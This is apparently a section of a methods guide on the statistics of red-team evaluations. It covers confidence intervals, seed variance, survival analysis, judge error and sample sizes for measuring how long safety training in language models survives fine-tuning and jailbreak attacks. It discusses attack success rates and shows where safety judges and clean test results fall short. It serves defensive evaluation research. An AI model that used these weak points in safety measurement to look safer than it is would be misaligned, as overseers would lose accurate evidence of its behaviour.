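Leaving out a source of variation also makes a confidence interval less reliable as the number of test items grows. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (Messing, 2026) found that ordinary 95% intervals contained the true value less often as items were added, because the intervals kept shrinking while the error from the choice of judge and prompt wording did not. An interval that ignores variation between seeds should fail in the same way.

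### Which interval suits which outcome

| Outcome | Suitable interval | Variation it covers |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal rate of one attacked model | Wilson | Prompts |
| Average refusal rate for a method | t interval over seeds | Safety training and attack |
| The same average, for new prompts as well | Bootstrap over seeds and prompts | Safety training, attack and prompts |
| Difference between two particular models | Paired differences on shared prompts | Prompts |
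| Steps until refusal falls below a threshold | Survival methods | Safety training and attack |

The textbook interval for a proportion, p ± 1.96 √(p(1 − p)/n), fails near 0% and 100%. If a model complies with none of 100 harmful prompts, it gives 0% ± 0. The Wilson interval runs from

(p + z²/2n − w) / (1 + z²/n) to (p + z²/2n + w) / (1 + z²/n)

where w = z √(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²) and z is 1.96. For 0 out of 100, it runs from 0% to 3.7%. In simulations with 3 to 100 questions, *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) found that only Wilson and Bayesian intervals were as reliable as they claimed to be at small sample sizes.

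A t interval over seeds treats each model's refusal rate as a single observation, no matter how many prompts were used to measure it. Lu and colleagues measured 3.0 points of protection at a later checkpoint, with a standard deviation of 4.5 over three seeds. The 95% interval runs from about −8 to 14 points, so the data are compatible with no protection and also with more than the 9.1 points measured at the original checkpoint.

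Welch's t-test is the usual choice when results may vary more for one method than for the other, but it can still give a false positive. In *How Many Random Seeds?*, Colas, Sigaud and Oudeyer (2018) compared two reinforcement-learning algorithms with the same true performance, using five seeds each, and Welch's test gave a p-value of 0.031. With so few seeds, rank-based tests can instead miss a real difference. *Longer Records, Broader Invariance* (2026) points out that the Wilcoxon signed-rank test can't reach p < 0.05 with five pairs, even if all five favour the same method, because the smallest possible two-sided p-value is 2/2⁵, or 0.0625.

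A bootstrap can cover seeds and prompts together. Sellam, Yadlowsky and colleagues (2021), in *The MultiBERTs*, developed a version for claims about a training procedure rather than one trained model. Applied to durability, it works like this:

1. Draw S models at random from the S attacked models, allowing repeats.
2. Draw N prompts from the N test prompts in the same way.
3. Average the refusals of the drawn models on the drawn prompts.
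4. Repeat this thousands of times and take the range that contains the middle 95% of the averages.

To compare two methods, the researcher draws the same prompts for both. Drawing matching seeds makes sense only if the models come in real pairs, for example when both models in a pair start from the same pretrained checkpoint. *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Easy Training Data for Hard Tasks* (2024) kept the test questions paired but drew the seeds separately.

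With few seeds, this bootstrap gives intervals that are too narrow. Resampling from five values understates their spread, and the method doesn't account for uncertainty in that spread. In the example above, it would give roughly ±11 points instead of ±15. In close cases, the choice of interval can change the conclusion. *On Cross-Validation for Hyperparameter Optimization of Deep Learning Image Classifiers* (2026) calculated three kinds of interval for each of 45 comparisons, and in 14 of them, some intervals included zero while others did not.

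Some studies resample only the test questions. *Mathematical Transfer in LLMs Follows Reasoning Approach More Than Topic* (2026) averages three training seeds before resampling and states that its intervals leave out training variation. It also reports each seed's result separately, so readers can at least see whether the seeds agree.

Pairing helps because two models tend to do badly on the same prompts. The researcher subtracts one model's score from the other's on each prompt and calculates the standard error of those differences. In Miller's example, a correlation of 0.5 between the models' scores reduces the variance by a third. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) estimates that on a coding test with 164 problems, pairing lowers the smallest detectable difference from 11 points to 8, and that also averaging several answers per problem lowers it to between 2 and 4.

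These gains apply when comparing two particular models. For two methods with five seeds each and 200 prompts, the standard error without pairing is 7.4 points, based on the figures behind the table above. If the prompts' difficulty correlates at 0.8 between the methods, pairing lowers the standard error only to 6.7 points, because most of the error comes from variation between seeds.

Prompts that share a template or topic also provide less information than the same number of independent prompts. If N prompts are divided into families of m, with a correlation of ρ within each family, the effective number of prompts is roughly N / (1 + (m − 1)ρ). With families of ten and a correlation of 0.1, 200 prompts provide about as much information as 105 independent ones.

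### When every attack fails

If an attack succeeds with probability p, all n independent runs fail with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. The one-sided 95% upper limit on p is the value that makes this 5%:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

If an attack fails in all of five runs, the 95% upper confidence limit on its success rate is 45%, so the defence could still fail almost half the time. After a single failed run the limit is 95%, and it takes 29 failed runs in a row to bring it below 10%.

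Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, examines how much a result with no harmful outputs should change anyone's mind. The measure is a likelihood ratio,

Λ = ((1 − q₁) / (1 − q₀))ⁿ

where q₁ is the probability that one trial succeeds against an unsafe model and q₀ the probability that it succeeds against a safe one. Kaur's main result is that clean tests give strong evidence about common harms and almost none about rare ones. With 520 prompts, a clean result favours a harm rate of 0.5% over one of 1% by about 14 to 1. It favours 0.05% over 0.1% by only 1.3 to 1.

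How large a difference the data can establish depends heavily on what counts as a trial. An expert who sends a hundred prompts, each adapted to the last answer, has run one trial in Kaur's analysis. By the same reasoning, a fine-tuning run is one trial, even if the researcher then tests the model on 1,000 prompts.

The formula also shows why a failed attack needs a control. Suppose an attack succeeds against 90% of fragile models and 10% of durable ones. One failure then favours durability by 9 to 1. If the attack instead succeeds against 85% of durable models, even five failures favour durability by less than 8 to 1. Attacking undefended twins gives an estimate of q₁. Estimating q₀ is harder, because it requires models already known to be durable. Failed runs are evidence only about the kind of attack the researcher tried, however many there are.

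Kaur treats comparing two models as a separate problem that takes more data. A one-sided test needs about 3,700 prompts per model to have an 80% chance of detecting a drop in the harm rate from 1% to 0.5%. Those rates correspond to refusing 99% and 99.5% of harmful requests, a gap of 0.7 in log-odds, so most tests will miss differences in starting strength of this size.

### Models that outlast the attack

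When the outcome is the number of steps until refusal falls below a threshold, some models may never get there before the attack ends. Suppose five models trained by each of two methods undergo an attack of 300 steps:

| | Steps until refusal falls below 50% |
|---|---|
| Method A | 120, 180, 260, over 300, over 300 |
| Method B | 60, 90, 140, 200, 240 |

Recording the two surviving models as failing at step 300 would make method A look less durable than it is, and dropping them would understate its durability even more. Medical researchers developed survival methods for studies that end while some patients are still alive. These methods count each surviving model as having lasted at least 300 steps.

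The Kaplan–Meier estimate multiplies the proportions of models that survive each failure time. For method A, it falls to 80% at step 120, to 4/5 × 3/4 = 60% at step 180, and to 40% at step 260. The median time to failure is therefore 260 steps, compared with 140 for method B. The log-rank test, which compares the two whole curves, gives a p-value of about 0.08. With five models per method, a gap of 120 steps in the medians is therefore not quite significant at the 5% level.

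If most of a method's models outlast the attack, the researcher can say only that the median time to failure is longer than the attack. Infrequent testing also makes failure times less precise. If the researcher tests a model every 100 steps and detects a failure, the model might have failed at any point since the previous test, so the analysis should use that range instead of the step at which the researcher detected the failure.

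### Error in the starting score

Erosion depends on two measurements, and both contribute error. If σ₀ and σ_T are the standard deviations of a method's refusal rates before and after the attack, ρ is the correlation between them, and each method has S independently trained models, then

Var(E_A − E_B) = (σ₀² + σ_T² − 2ρσ₀σ_T)_A / S + (σ₀² + σ_T² − 2ρσ₀σ_T)_B / S

with a further contribution from the choice of prompts. Here σ₀ includes real differences between the models and errors in measuring them. Using the same prompts before and after the attack cancels some of the luck in the prompts.

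When a researcher attacks a single model several times, any error in its starting score is the same in every run, so it doesn't average out. If each of two models has a starting error of 2 points, the difference in their erosion has an error of at least 2.8 points, however often the researcher repeats the attacks.

Subtracting the starting score narrows the interval only if one extra point at the start is worth more than half a point at the end. Regression on the starting score chooses the best weight and reduces the variance of the final score to about σ_T²(1 − ρ²). These are the standard deviations across seeds in two invented cases, in points:

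| | Start predicts the end well (ρ = 0.6) | Start predicts it poorly (ρ = 0.2) |
|---|---|---|
| Starting refusal | 5 | 8 |
| Refusal after the attack | 10 | 10 |
| Erosion | 8.1 | 11.5 |
| Refusal after the attack, adjusted by regression | 8.0 | 9.8 |

Regression loses this advantage when the methods start far apart, because it then relies on extrapolation. In the first case, with five models per method, the 95% interval for the difference in final refusal is about ±15 points without adjustment. Adjustment narrows it to ±12 if the methods' starting averages are equal, but widens it to ±18 if they are 10 points apart. Matching the starting points therefore makes the estimate more precise as well as less biased.

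### When two rates are comparable at all

A narrow interval is of little use if the two numbers measure different things. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) sets two conditions for comparing attack success rates. It must make sense to compare the underlying quantities (conceptual coherence), and the measured rates must be valid measures of those quantities.

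Chouldechova and colleagues criticise a study that reported a success rate of 89% for its own method of tricking a model and 31% for a rival. The study sampled 392 answers per prompt for its own method and kept the one that looked most harmful, but sampled only one for the rival. A prompt that works 1% of the time has a 98% chance of working at least once in 392 attempts. When Chouldechova and colleagues put plain harmful requests to Llama 2 up to 50 times each at a high temperature, 83% of the requests succeeded at least once.

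Their analysis leaves out fine-tuning attacks, which they say need a different set-up, but the first condition is easy to apply to these attacks too. The worst result from 40 attack settings isn't comparable with the result of a single run, and refusal after 100 steps isn't comparable with refusal after 500.

The second condition can fail because of the prompts. Chouldechova and colleagues examined ten supposedly harmful prompts about political activities and judged that only one clearly broke the policy it was meant to test. If a durability test contains many such prompts, a model can refuse less often on the test without becoming more dangerous.

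### Judge errors

Measurements can also fail because of the judge. Suppose a model gives harmful answers to a share α of prompts. If the judge catches a share TPR of the harmful answers (its true positive rate) and wrongly flags a share FPR of the others (its false positive rate), the expected measured rate is

measured rate = TPR × α + FPR × (1 − α)

If the judge has the same TPR and FPR on two models, it shrinks the measured difference between them. With a TPR of 0.9 and an FPR of 0.1, a true gap of 10 points appears as 8. If the rates differ between the models, the judge can show a gap where none exists. In an example from Chouldechova and colleagues, two models both succumb to half of the attacks, and the judge classifies about 80% of each model's answers correctly. But its TPR and FPR are 0.76 and 0.16 on the first model and 0.90 and 0.30 on the second, so the measured rates are 46%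 and 60%. More prompts or seeds would only narrow the interval around this false difference of 14 points.

Safety-training methods can easily cause the judge's errors to differ between models, because they teach models to write different kinds of refusal. An attack may also change how a model writes, so the judge's errors can differ before and after the attack and distort the measured erosion even for a single model.

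*How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?* (2026) found that a dedicated classifier flagged too many answers, while general language models acting as judges missed many harmful ones. It suggests multiplying the classifier's measured rate by its precision, the share of flagged answers that really are harmful. This removes false alarms but doesn't restore missed cases. In the example above it would give 38% and 45%, which still leaves a false gap of 7 points. Solving the formula for α corrects both errors:

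α = (measured rate − FPR) / (TPR − FPR)

This gives 50% for both models. The researcher needs people to label a sample of answers from each method, before and after the attack, to estimate the two error rates. Uncertainty in those estimates widens the final interval. Checking that the judge agrees with people on ordinary answers isn't enough, since *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) reports that judges performed only slightly better than chance on answers to adversarial attacks.

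Using several judges reduces the effect of choosing any one of them. In a safety test that Messing analysed, the choice among three judges accounted for 44% of the variance in the average score, while prompt wording accounted for under 0.5%. *Ask Which, Not How Good* (Anand, 2026) shows that the variance from judges disagreeing about particular models is divided by the number of judges, so adding test items can't reduce it, just as adding prompts can't reduce seed variance. Using more judges doesn't help with errors that they all share.

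### Seeds needed to detect a 10-point difference

A researcher planning an experiment has to choose the smallest difference worth detecting (δ), the risk of a false alarm, and the probability of detecting a real difference of that size, called power. With a 5% two-sided test and 80% power, the number of seeds per method is approximately

S = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × σ²_seed / δ²

For a seed standard deviation of 10 points and a difference of 10 points, this gives 15.7 models per method. Allowing for uncertainty in the standard deviation raises the number to 17. A 20-point difference would need 6 models per method, and a 5-point difference would need 64.

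These numbers assume unlimited prompts. With the variances used earlier, the experiment needs about 22 models per method if they share 200 prompts, and about 18 if they share 1,000. The researcher should estimate the seed standard deviation from a pilot with the same attack, because half the standard deviation would require only about a third as many seeds.

With a standard deviation of 10 points across seeds, a comparison using five seeds per method has only a 29% chance of detecting a true 10-point difference. An observed difference must be about 15 points or more to be significant, so any difference detected would overstate the true one.

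This table uses invented numbers to show how a researcher could report an experiment with 18 models per method and 1,000 prompts. Standard deviations across models are in brackets, and the intervals cover variation between seeds.

| | Method A | Method B | Difference (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests refused before the attack | 93% (3) | 90% (4) | 3 (1 to 5) |
| Harmless requests refused before the attack | 8% (3) | 9% (3) | −1 (−3 to 1) |
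| Harmful requests refused after the attack | 55% (10) | 45% (10) | 10 (3 to 17) |
| Erosion | 38 (9) | 45 (9) | −7 (−13 to −1) |
| Lowest refusal rate after any attack | 36% | 27% | |
| Judge's TPR / FPR after the attack | 0.91 / 0.06 | 0.90 / 0.07 | |

The full report would add over-refusal after the attack, general ability before and after it, and the judge's error rates before it. A note under the table should give the attack's data, steps and learning rate, the number of prompt families, and the random choices that each seed changed. It should also name the main outcome, which the researcher has to choose before running the attacks. If 20 outcomes were tested and none truly differed, about one would still be significant at the 5% level by chance. An appendix should give the results for each of the 36 models so that other researchers can calculate a different interval.
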